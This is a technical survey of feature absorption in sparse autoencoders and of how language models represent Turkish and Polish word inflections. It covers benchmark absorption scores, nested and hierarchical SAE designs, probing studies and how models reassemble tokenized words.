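The "short" example comes from a dictionary for layer 3 with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. Its main "starts with S" feature has an F1 of 0.81, but on the word "short" a "short" feature is active instead. The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation is about five times as strong as the main feature's, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, setting the rest to zero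 had almost no effect. The model was therefore relying on the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more frequent in wider SAEs and at lower L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. No SAE's letter features were as accurate as the probes. At low L0 the features were precise but missed many words, and raising L0 made them catch more words but also respond to wrong ones. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but it differed by letter, so no single setting suits every concept.

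They also tried to make the model name a different letter by switching off the feature for the true letter and switching on another letter's feature. The edit worked completely on some words and did nothing on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off the main feature has no effect on a word where it is already off.

The test was deliberately strict. It did not count cases in which the main feature was weakly active instead of off, or cases in which several features shared the missing component. It also worked only up to layer 17 of the model's 26. After that, the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer, so changing features at the original word no longer affects the answer.

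### The version in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, relaxed these restrictions. They kept the probes and the search for main features but replaced the check on the model's answer with a calculation on the directions. If *p* is the probe's direction with length 1, then feature *i* contributes *f<sub>i</sub>(x) d<sub>i</sub>* · *p* to the letter's presence in the reconstruction. Let *M* be the main features and *A* the other features with a positive contribution. If the main features together contribute less than the activation itself contains, the word's score is

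$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot p \;+\; \sum_{i \in M} f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot p}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The dictionary's score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose that the activation for "short" contains 10 units of "starts with S". The main feature contributes 2, the "short" feature 5 and a third feature 1. The features other than the main one contribute 6 of these 8 units, so the score is 0.75. The original rule would have counted no absorption for this word, because the main feature is still active. The new version works at every layer and detects the weak activations expected from the toy models in the previous section, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed component.

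The score may also overcount absorption. Its definition includes a minimum contribution, a minimum cosine similarity and a maximum number of absorbing features, but the published settings are 0, −1 and the size of the whole dictionary, which effectively turns all three filters off. Any feature that happens to overlap slightly with the letter's direction adds to the score, and features that overlap negatively do not subtract from it. The score is therefore safer for comparing dictionaries than for estimating how many words a feature misses.

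Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption got worse with width in every design except the Matryoshka SAE, where it rose only slightly. A higher L0 reduced absorption. The patterns were different on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They attributed this to the model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling. The same problem could arise with Polish or Turkish in a model that has seen little of the language. If the model barely represents the dative, we can't judge the dictionary by a poor score for the dative feature.

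### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is the design that Bussmann and colleagues proposed as a remedy for splitting, absorption and composition. It has one dictionary whose features stand in a fixed order, and training requires several opening stretches of that order to rebuild the activation on their own:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

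Here *x̂<sub>m</sub>* is the reconstruction from the first *m* features alone. The full loss also includes a term that is standard in TopK SAEs. In the main experiment, the values of *m* were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

In an ordinary SAE, a general feature can stay inactive wherever a narrower one supplies the same information. In this design, that increases the reconstruction error if the narrower feature comes later in the order. Suppose that a plural feature is among the first 2,048 and a feature for *kitaplar* ('books') is number 50,000. If the plural feature did not activate on *kitaplar*, the four smaller dictionaries would have to reconstruct the word without either feature, and four of the five error terms would rise.

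Bussmann and colleagues show absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, the SAE had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", and the general feature no longer responded to those names. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both the specific features and a general one that still responded to those names.

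On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar BatchTopK SAE. The BatchTopK SAE has no nesting and applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also resembled each other less, which Bussmann and colleagues take as a sign of less composition. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 per cent of the variation in the activations instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

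Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has since weakened. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's metrics and advised against using two on which Matryoshka SAEs had done especially well. Both are meant to measure how cleanly a dictionary isolates concepts, but at some settings their scores fell as an SAE was trained for longer. The audit excluded the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific fault and isn't a general measure of quality. Nobody seems to have established how much absorption scores vary by chance. A difference between 0.05 and 0.49 is probably too large to be noise. But for most of the audited metrics, Chanin found that differences between similar SAEs were much smaller than the variation caused by the random seed and the point in training, so small differences in absorption may be noise too.

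For inflection, how well nesting protects a general feature depends on the feature's position in the dictionary. Nesting doesn't stop a *kitaplar* feature from absorbing a plural feature in the same stretch of the dictionary, because every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other. A feature gets an early place by being useful for a large share of the training text. If that text is mostly English, a feature for the English plural may well be among the first 2,048, while a feature for the Turkish locative comes much later, alongside features for common Turkish words that could absorb it. This is an inference from the loss function, and no published result addresses it directly.

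### Low-level features under high-level ones

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the SAE's structure. They start from evidence that models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a second vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The top level of their SAE works like a TopK SAE, with 32 features active per token. Beneath each high-level feature is a small SAE with 16 or 64 low-level features in a space of four or eight dimensions. The small SAE runs only if its high-level feature is active, so a token can activate "corgi" only if it also activates "dog". At most one low-level feature in each small SAE can be active. As in the Matryoshka SAE, the loss includes the error of the top level alone, at a tenth of the normal weight.

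They trained it on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. About half came from English Wikipedia and the rest from 128 Wikipedias in other languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features. On SAEBench's first-letter test, absorption was lower and rose less steeply as the dictionary got wider.

One of their illustrations is unusually relevant to inflection. It shows a high-level feature for marriage that responds to English text and to Serbian *svadba* and Hindi *shaadi*, both meaning 'wedding'. The example passages for one of its low-level features contain "divorce", "divorces", "divorcing" and "divorcée", so a single narrow feature appears to cover several forms of one verb and noun. However, the researchers chose the illustration to show hierarchy, and a handful of the strongest examples would not reveal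 cases where the feature fails to fire.

Muchane and colleagues also measured redundancy across languages. They and others had noticed that SAEs often have separate features for equivalent items in different languages, such as a French full stop and an English one, even though the underlying model shares features between languages. They sampled 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash translate them into French, Spanish and German. For each version, they took the eight strongest features on the last token. They counted the features that appeared in only one of the two languages' sets, which gives 0 if the sets are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. The last two columns convert the averages into the number of features shared, out of eight.

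| Language pair | Features not shared, standard SAE | Features not shared, hierarchical SAE | Shared, standard | Shared, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 9.772 | 8.448 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| English and Spanish | 9.598 | 8.190 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| English and German | 10.938 | 9.372 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| French and Spanish | 7.170 | 5.748 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| French and German | 9.038 | 7.306 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
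| Spanish and German | 9.270 | 7.476 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The hierarchical SAE has 14 to 20 per cent less redundancy for all six pairs, which amounts to less than one additional shared feature out of eight. Even for French and Spanish, the closest pair, about three of the eight features differ.

This is the closest published result on these designs to a test of inflection, because it measures whether items with the same meaning but different forms activate the same features. But it is not a direct test. The comparison uses the final token of each passage, which may be a full stop or, because word order differs between languages, a word that does not match the last word of the translation. There is no figure for unrelated passages, so it is unclear how many of the shared features would be active on almost any final token. English shares fewer features with German than with French or Spanish, which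 could be due to German's case marking on articles and adjectives or to its word order.

The improvement may also depend partly on which features are counted. A hierarchical SAE can move language-specific details into its low-level features, so a comparison that covers only high-level features would miss them even though they are still in the dictionary. This arrangement would suit someone who wants one high-level feature for "book" in every language, with lower-level features for the differences between languages.

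### Features with assigned parents

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, go further and give a feature an explicit parent within the same dictionary. The dictionary has two or four levels. A feature can take any feature from a lower-numbered level as its parent, or have no parent at all, and its strength becomes zero whenever its parent is off:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

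The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors at each level, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand steps, training also moves features that have stopped activating to parents that are often active or leave a large error, because more children could help there.

Cao and colleagues added the second ingredient, the loss, because the usual method of finding hierarchies in an existing dictionary can mislead. That method calls one feature the parent of another if it is almost always active when the other is. They found that a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", passed this test as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was faintly active on those words for no apparent reason. They therefore also require both features to point towards the narrower concept, as judged by a probe trained to detect it.

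Cao and colleagues compared the designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features and L0 values from 32 to 80. The Tree SAE had far less absorption than a TopK SAE and about as much as a Matryoshka SAE. It did better than the Matryoshka SAE at a width of about 6,000 and roughly the same at 49,000. It also reconstructed the activations more accurately than both. It merged concepts slightly more often than the Matryoshka SAE, and they list its high number of dead features as a limitation. Given what the audit found about similar SAEs, the results support treating the Tree and Matryoshka designs as tied on absorption, and both as clearly better than a flat dictionary.

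### A paradigm is a grid

All three designs are based on the assumption that concepts form a hierarchy, with "corgi" under "dog" and "comma" under "punctuation mark". But the Turkish word *kitaplar* ("books") belongs under both *kitap* ("book") and plural, and neither of these belongs under the other. Inflected forms like this make up a grid, with lexemes along one side and grammatical values along the other.

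A Tree SAE allows each feature only one parent. If the feature for *kitaplar* sits under *kitap*, then *kitap* must be active whenever the *kitaplar* feature is, which closes the gap in the lexeme feature. Nothing forces the plural feature to be active, so it could still be absorbed. A hierarchical SAE could also place the forms under *kitap*, as low-level features. This would keep one feature for the lexeme but repeat the plural under every noun. With 16 or 64 low-level features, it could hold the common forms but not all 84. Alternatively, it could have high-level features for both *kitap* and plural, which is the factored code, but the structure doesn't require this.

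A Matryoshka SAE doesn't impose a tree, so it can protect both *kitap* and plural if both come early enough. In theory, it is the most promising of the three for inflection. With 10,000 nouns, though, most lexeme features can't be among the first 2,048, and the plural feature is much more likely to come early than *kitap* is. Nesting would therefore protect grammatical values better than lexemes, while a tree might do the reverse.

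### What first letters leave out

None of the scores so far can settle these questions, because spelling differs from inflection in ways that affect absorption. A token's first letter never changes, so the model can retrieve it without using context, while the number of *książki* ('of a book' or 'books') depends on the words around it. The tests also use only single-token words, which excludes most long Turkish forms. Their labels come from the English alphabet, so they score even a multilingual model only on its handling of English letters.

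Models also use first letters and inflection differently. A model seldom needs the first letter of "short", whereas a plural subject regularly affects the verb in Polish. A direction that the model uses more may be longer or vary more in strength, and either would change the saving from absorption. The rates measured on first letters could therefore be too high or too low for inflection, and there is no good way to guess which.

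The test also doesn't cover composition well. *Kitaplar* implies plural just as "short" implies S, so the test can be applied to a gap in the plural feature. But a dictionary could also have no general plural feature, only separate ones for "plural dative", "plural locative" and so on. The search for main features would then find several of them, and the dictionary might get a good absorption score because together they miss nothing. Researchers therefore need to report the number of main features alongside the score.

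### How the test could run on a paradigm

Nobody appears to have run the test on inflected forms with any of these designs. The components needed to do so already exist, and the calculation takes little compute. Karvonen and colleagues report that SAEBench's absorption test takes 33 minutes to set up and 26 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, for dictionaries of 16,000 features.

A version of the absorption test for inflection could replace the list of English words with a treebank, a collection of sentences where every word is labeled with its lexeme and grammatical values. The researcher would run the sentences through the model and record the activations at the last token of each noun, where the model has processed the whole form. Karvonen and colleagues also record activations at the last token in another part of SAEBench, when a name has several tokens.

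Next, a plural probe should be trained on some nouns and tested on others, or it might just memorise which words are plural. A probe for *kitap* should be trained on some forms of the word and tested on the rest. If it recognises *kitaplar* without having been trained on it, the activations contain something common to the forms, so a gap in the SAE's feature comes from the dictionary. Lexeme probes would be possible only for common nouns, because treebanks contain few forms of rarer ones. Automatically labelled text could supply more examples, but would introduce some errors.

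With the probes in place, the search for main features and the list of misses can follow the original procedure. Researchers could then use the SAEBench score to find where the missing component went. For Polish, they can also run a stricter check on the model's behaviour by removing a feature and seeing whether the model's preference between two verb forms changes. The verb is *leży* ('is lying') after *książka* ('book') and *leżą* ('are lying') after *książki* ('books'). This check wouldn't work for *kitaplar*, because Turkish verbs usually stay singular when a plural subject refers to things rather than people.

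The codes described in the previous section would leave different traces:

| Code | Main features for plural | Nouns that they miss | Where the missing plural component is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | One | Almost none | Nowhere else |
| Merged endings | Several, each active on many nouns | Few | Nowhere else |
| Whole-form features for common words | One | Common plurals such as *kitaplar* | In the features for those words |

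Studies should report results separately for each band of word frequency, each language and each dictionary width. Frequency matters most, because the argument from the training loss predicts gaps on common forms and not on rare ones. It also means that the miss rate depends on whether one counts distinct forms or occurrences. Suppose a plural feature misses 20 of 1,000 plural forms, but these 20 make up 30 per cent of the plurals in ordinary text. The miss rate is 2 per cent by form and 30 per cent by occurrence. The first-letter test counts every word once, so it measures the rate by form, but a user who relied on the feature to find plurals in ordinary text would miss 30 per cent of them.

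Under the idealized arithmetic in the previous section, misses within a paradigm should cover whole blocks of forms. An isolated miss at *kitaplarımızda* ('in our books') would therefore suggest that the model stores something about that form as a unit.

### Controls

A raw difference in absorption between English and Turkish would be hard to interpret, because tokenizers split Turkish words more often. If a Turkish plural feature has fewer gaps, the reason may be that *-lar* had its own token. A fair comparison would match English and Turkish forms by number of tokens, with the results for split forms listed in a separate column.

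Researchers also need to match forms by how often they occur in the SAE's training text. Rare forms seldom get features of their own, so a dictionary trained on little Turkish might show no absorption because it has few features for Turkish words. To rule this out, a researcher should first check that the dictionary has a reasonably accurate plural feature for the language. A low absorption score is good evidence that absorption is rare only if that feature has a high F1.

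Syncretism complicates the labels because one form can have several meanings. The Polish word *książki*, for example, can mean 'books' or 'of a book'. If a plural feature responds only to the spelling, counting its activations on 'of a book' as correct would overstate how well it detects plurals. Ambiguous forms should therefore have their own category, with the two meanings scored separately. They shouldn't be left out, because absorption can occur without a perfect hierarchy. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, the narrower concept came with the general one 95 per cent of the time and alone otherwise. When both were present, the general feature still weakened to 0.67 instead of 1. A form that is usually but not always plural could have the same effect.

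Finally, the absorption score needs a baseline, because SAEBench's settings count every small overlap and even a meaningless direction will produce some apparent absorption. Repeating the calculation with shuffled plural labels would show how much. Training each SAE with several random seeds would show whether a difference between two designs, or between Polish and English, is larger than the difference between two runs of the same design.

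## Do language models represent a word and its inflection separately?

A factored code suits a dictionary only if the model itself has one direction for *kitap* ('book'), another for plural, and so on. If each form had an unrelated direction, a whole-form SAE feature for *kitaplar* ('books') would describe the model correctly. There is good evidence that models have separate directions for number and tense, but weaker evidence that all forms of a lexeme share a direction, and almost none that they do in Turkish.

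### Probing 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the broadest test, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using treebanks in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They tested only six models in each language other than English: a small model trained on that language alone, four versions of Qwen2.5, and mT5. They ran whole sentences through each model and recorded the target words' activations at every layer. If a tokenizer had split a word, they used the activation of its last piece.

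At each layer they trained one set of probes to identify the word's lexeme, out of thousands, and another to identify its inflection, out of four to nine classes. The English classes are singular, plural, past, third person, the base form, and the three degrees of adjectives. For each task they compared a linear probe, which scores every class by a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with a small neural network (an MLP) with 64 hidden units, which can learn more complicated boundaries.

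Linear probes identified inflection easily, scoring above 0.9 in most layers for five languages and about 0.8 to 0.9 for Turkish. Their accuracy on lexemes fell in the later layers. The table gives the linear-probe results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested in all six languages.

| Language | Lexeme, input | Lexeme, ¼ depth | Lexeme, ½ depth | Lexeme, last layer | Inflection, ¼ depth | Inflection, last layer |
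|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| German | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Turkish | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Li and Subramani write that lexeme accuracy drops most in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. Their layer-by-layer results don't support this for linear probes, which score between 0.61 and 0.80 at the last layer of the six models. Only the MLP probes end near 0.25, at 0.23 to 0.44.

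The MLP scores probably depend more on the probe than on Turkish. At the input of the Turkish-only model, the linear probe scores 0.98 and the MLP 0.60 on the same activations, so the activations contain the information and the MLP fails to learn it. The MLP has to distinguish thousands of lexemes using 64 units, with few examples of each. The linear probe scores in the table fall by 0.20 for Turkish between quarter depth and the last layer, which is not unusual compared with 0.17 for English and 0.29 for German.

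### Why high accuracy is not enough

A probe can score well by memorising words. To measure this, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random class and trained the same probes on these control labels. *Kitap* and *kitaplar* would then usually have different labels, and *kitap* might share one with an unrelated verb. Their measure of real linguistic information is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

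If the forms of a lexeme share a direction, what the probe learns from *kitap* should help it with *kitaplar*, but only with the real labels, so selectivity should be positive. If the forms have unrelated directions, the probe has to learn each one separately in both tasks, and selectivity should be close to zero.

Selectivity for inflection is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so plural nouns evidently share something that an arbitrary group of words does not. Li and Subramani describe selectivity for lexemes as close to zero, which holds in Turkish. At quarter depth in Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe scores 0.974 on Turkish lexemes and 0.976 on random labels. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, but the real labels give no advantage at the last layer either, where the scores are 0.78 and 0.80.

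A probe cannot predict the random label of a form it wasn't trained on, so a control score of 0.976 means that almost every Turkish test word also appeared in training in the same form. The high lexeme accuracy shows that the activation identifies the form *kitaplar*, but not that the model's representation of *kitaplar* has anything in common with its representation of *kitap*.

Chinese provides a check on this reading because its data have 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 forms, so identifying the lexeme is nearly the same task as identifying the form. Selectivity should therefore be about zero however the model represents words, and the measured value is about zero. The Turkish data have about three forms per lexeme, so a direction shared by those forms could have helped identify the lexeme.

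Russian also has about three forms per lexeme, but halfway through Qwen2.5-7B the linear probe correctly identifies 83 per cent of lexemes and only 62 per cent of random labels. In English the difference is about 10 percentage points from quarter depth onwards. "Close to zero" therefore understates the difference in these languages, particularly Russian, where forms of the same lexeme do seem to share part of their representation. The Turkish result may partly reflect the small treebank, which has about 21,000 words against 193,000 for Russian. If the test contains hardly any new forms, it is unlikely to reveal a shared direction.

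The control labels also affect how to interpret the fall in accuracy with depth. In English, between the input and three-quarters depth of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy drops by 0.11 on lexemes but by 0.25 on random labels, so information about the exact form fades faster than information about the lexeme. Similarly, early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B have higher lexeme accuracy but lower selectivity than late ones. This would fit a model that gradually replaces the identity of individual words with something more general, though task difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, since the lexeme task has far more classes than the inflection task and many of them are rare.

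The inflection result is also limited because the study sorts Turkish words into only seven classes, whereas Altinok counted 1,095 combinations of grammatical values. Seven classes cannot cover Turkish tense, case and possession, so the test cannot show whether the endings for 'in' or 'our' have their own directions. The result looks more secure for number and tense, at least in English. Averaged over layers, linear probes recognise over 97 per cent of plurals in every English model with a published breakdown, but only 63 to 91 per cent of superlatives, which are rare.

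### Moving a word from one inflection to another

Because a probe might detect a pattern that the model doesn't use, Li and Subramani tried to change a word's inflection by editing its activation. To turn a past tense such as "jumped" into an *-ing* form, for example, they took the average activation of *-ing* forms, subtracted a multiple of the average for the other classes, and added the result to the word's activation. They did this for 1,000 test words, with multiples from 1 to 100. In most models, the edit changed the predicted class for 98 to 100 per cent of the words, at every depth. The exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, where this percentage dropped suddenly about three-quarters of the way through the model.

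However, the predictions came from the linear probe, not from the language model. The probe learned its boundaries from the same class averages that define the edit, so a large enough edit will almost certainly change its prediction. The test confirms that the classes lie in consistent directions, but not that the model would treat "jumped" as "jumping" after the edit. Li and Subramani acknowledge that checking this would require looking at the text the model produces.

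Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, did compare their results with the model's own output. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, prompts with eight worked examples of a relation such as singular to plural, followed by a new word. Normally the model computes its answer through some twenty further layers. They replaced that computation with a single matrix:

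$$o \approx W s$$

Here *s* is the activation of the input word in an early-to-middle layer, and *o* is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix *W* gives how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes, averaged over example pairs that don't include the test word. They also tried an affine version, which rescales *Ws* and adds a fixed vector *b*. An approximation counted as faithful if its top predicted token matched the model's.

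| Relations in GPT-J | Matrix only | Matrix plus fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations, such as facts and word meanings | 40% | 61% |

The same matrix also works for words that were not used to build it, so GPT-J seems to form the plurals of many nouns with one operation rather than storing each plural separately.

Xia and Kalita found that adding a fixed vector to *s* did not reproduce morphology. But *s* represents the word in the prompt, while *o* comes from a different layer and represents a prediction, so the failure shows that a fixed vector can't replace twenty layers of processing. Within one layer, which is where an SAE operates, the code could still be factored, with "books" represented as "book" plus a constant plural direction.

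Xia and Kalita also tested Czech, French, German, Hungarian, Portuguese, Serbian, Swedish and Turkish, using Llama-7b and only one inflectional relation, plural. For German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, they report averages of 56 per cent for the matrix alone and 68 per cent with the fixed vector, well below the English figures. Even these could be too high for an agglutinative language. If the tokenizer splits Turkish *kitaplar* into *kitap* and *lar*, the first token of the correct answer is just the input word, and an approximation that copied the stem would count as faithful. Their English examples do show a preference for full forms over bare stems. They did not test whether editing *s* changes the model's answer.

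Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, report even stronger results. They joined the vectors of two related English words, such as a singular and its plural, into one vector, then looked for a matrix that maps every related pair to zero while keeping unrelated pairs at a distance of at least 1. For all ten inflectional relations, the error was zero in GloVe (a set of fixed word vectors), RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Relations of meaning had average errors of 0.81 to 0.92.

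This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method would probably give zero for almost any vectors. A joined pair of GloVe vectors has 600 numbers, and each inflectional relation has only about 100 pairs. A matrix that sends 100 given vectors to zero always exists in 600 dimensions, and it will normally not send unrelated pairs to zero. The researchers did not test the matrix on new pairs.

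The errors may also be larger for relations of meaning because those relations are many-to-many. Suppose that "car–wheel", "car–engine" and "bicycle–wheel" are related pairs. The joined vector for "bicycle–engine" equals the second plus the third minus the first, so any matrix that maps those three to zero also maps "bicycle–engine" to zero, even though bicycles have no engine. Some error is therefore unavoidable, whatever the word vectors are. This problem doesn't arise for inflectional pairs, which are one-to-one.

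The additive picture has better support at the level of sentences. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They isolated syntax by averaging the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, and isolated meaning by averaging the activations of one sentence's translations into six languages, including Turkish. When they removed the component along the syntax average from pairs of sentences with the same structure, much of the similarity between them disappeared.

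Removing the meaning average hardly affected syntactic similarity, but removing the syntax average weakened similarity of meaning more. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that a model encodes meaning and syntax in a partly linear and partly separable way. Someone could run the same experiment on words, with one average over the forms of *kitap* and another over the plurals of many nouns.

### When a word arrives in pieces

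All of this treats a word as having one activation vector, but a Turkish word that the tokenizer has split has several.

Suppose the tokenizer cuts *kitaplar* into *kitap* and *lar*. Models such as Qwen and Llama process text from left to right, so the activation at *kitap* cannot depend on what comes after it. After the same preceding words, it is exactly the same whether the text continues with *lar* or with a new word. Any SAE feature that is active there is active for both forms, so a whole-form feature for *kitaplar* can only exist at *lar*. (This breaks down when the stem changes its spelling, as in *kitabım* 'my book', which probably starts with a different token.)

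Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that the last piece of a split word usually represents the whole word, rather than just a plural suffix. They took English words that are single tokens, such as "cats", and split them into arbitrary pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama 2 7B, they checked which token in the model's vocabulary had the input vector closest to the last piece's activation. By layer 15, the closest token was the original word in more than 80 per cent of cases.

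For words that the tokenizer itself splits, researchers put the last piece's activation into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. With activations from the best layers, the model produced the full word 64 per cent of the time. For 23 per cent of words, no layer's activation worked, so the model often reassembles split words, but not always.

In one experiment on words with endings, Kaplan and colleagues split "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They looked at what each feedforward layer, the part of a layer that processes one token at a time, added to the activation at "ing". Some of these additions resembled the vector for "eating". When they removed those additions, which occurred in about 5 per cent of the layers, the share of words they could recover at the last piece fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of additions at random made little difference.

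They interpret this as the model looking up "eating" in an internal lexicon. If so, a whole-form feature for "eating" might reflect a real unit in the model, even though the input split the word cleanly in two. But the test only measures whether the result resembles the vector for "eating". That vector could be the sum of an "eat" direction and an "-ing" direction, in which case a factored code would still describe it well.

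Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, argue against a simple lookup. They split single-token English words and scored each split by how similar the last piece's late-layer activation was to that of the intact word. They then paired splits that worked with splits that failed. For example, "po" + "or" works but "err" + "or" fails, although the last piece is the same. At the model's second layer, they copied the output of attention, the component that moves information between tokens, from the successful split into the failed one. Averaged over thousands of pairs, this closed 53 per cent of the gap to the word from the successful split.

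When the first piece was the same and the last piece differed, copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the feedforward output closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feedforward part combines it with the last one. As the researchers raised the feedforward output from zero to its normal strength, similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, whereas a lookup would more likely have produced a jump. They found the same two stages in twelve models. The process took one to five layers in most, and five to ten in those with an older way of encoding word order.

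Splitting a word at its suffix doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the pieces as that word. In one example, the model treats "ad" + "vanced" much like the whole word "advanced". But after "advance" + "d", the split a linguist would prefer, it predicts "raft" or "iet" next, as if the "d" had started a new word.

As the last piece of a split word comes to represent the whole word, the piece itself seems to become harder to decode from the model's activations. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on activations from two Llama models to predict the current token and its neighbours. Accuracy for both the current token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers at the last piece of a split word, but not at other tokens. An SAE trained on a middle layer is therefore less likely to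 learn a feature for the bare letters *lar* than one trained near the input.

None of these three studies examines inflection in a language like Turkish. Busigin and Pinter can only study words that have a single-token version to compare with, which excludes most long Turkish forms. Feucht and colleagues study only English and have in mind words whose pieces mean nothing separately, such as "northeastern" cut into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A model may be less likely to discard the pieces of *kitap* + *lar* ("book" + plural), because their meanings combine to give the meaning of the word.

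In their one Arabic experiment, Kaplan and colleagues added split words to Llama 2's vocabulary as new tokens, with vectors based on the reassembled last piece. The model predicted the new tokens correctly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the first piece of those words before the change. Reassembly evidently works in at least one other morphologically rich language, though this experiment did not separate stems from endings.

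### Do awkward cuts make these languages harder to learn?

If models depended on separating stems cleanly from endings, they should perform worst on agglutinative languages, which have the most boundaries to get wrong. Models do perform worse on these languages. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, with training text matched by token count. Morphological type still helped predict performance after they accounted for model size, amount of text and language family.

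They tested three explanations. The first was that tokenizers cut words at points that don't match morpheme boundaries, such as "boo" + "ks" for "books". They created MorphScore, the share of split words that the tokenizer cuts at a marked morpheme boundary, and applied it to 22 languages, half agglutinative and half fusional. They found no evidence that alignment explains the gap. The second explanation was that tokenizers compress some languages poorly or use their vocabulary unevenly, and they found some support for it.

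The third explanation was the amount of data. Languages need different numbers of bytes to express the same content, because of their scripts and word lengths, so datasets with the same number of bytes can contain different amounts of information. When Arnett and Bergen corrected for this, the gap shrank more than with either of the other two explanations. They conclude that no language is harder for a model to learn because of its morphological type.

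Two models could predict Turkish equally well even if one has separate directions for stems and endings and the other has a direction for each common form, so a model's score isn't enough to determine which representation it uses. But the result matters for comparing dictionaries. If a Turkish plural feature turns out worse than an English one, the model may simply have learned from less Turkish than English, and matching the two languages by number of tokens wouldn't remove that difference.

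Tokenizers that cut words at their morphemes would allow a more direct test. *Morpheus* (2026) proposes one for Turkish, designed to give *kitap* and its inflected forms related vectors from the start, but leaves building a full language model with it to later work. Training two models that differ only in whether their tokenizer cuts at morphemes would show whether such cuts lead a model to separate stem and ending more cleanly.

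### Does reading the last piece explain the Turkish fall?

Li and Subramani's probes used only the last piece of each word, which in Turkish is often a suffix. The median word in Altinok's data has two morphemes, so at least half the words have something attached to the stem. A probe given only *lar* from *kitaplar* ("books") cannot identify the stem *kitap*. The model may therefore have represented the lexeme at an earlier token, which the probes did not examine.

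The splitting of words into tokens explains the low scores at the input. Before the first layer, each token has only its own vocabulary vector, and in Qwen2.5-7B the probe identifies 53 per cent of Turkish lexemes and 32 per cent of Russian ones, compared with 92 per cent in English. By a quarter of the way through the layers, it identifies more than 95 per cent in all three languages. Information about the stem has reached the word's last token by then, much as research on how models reassemble split words would predict.

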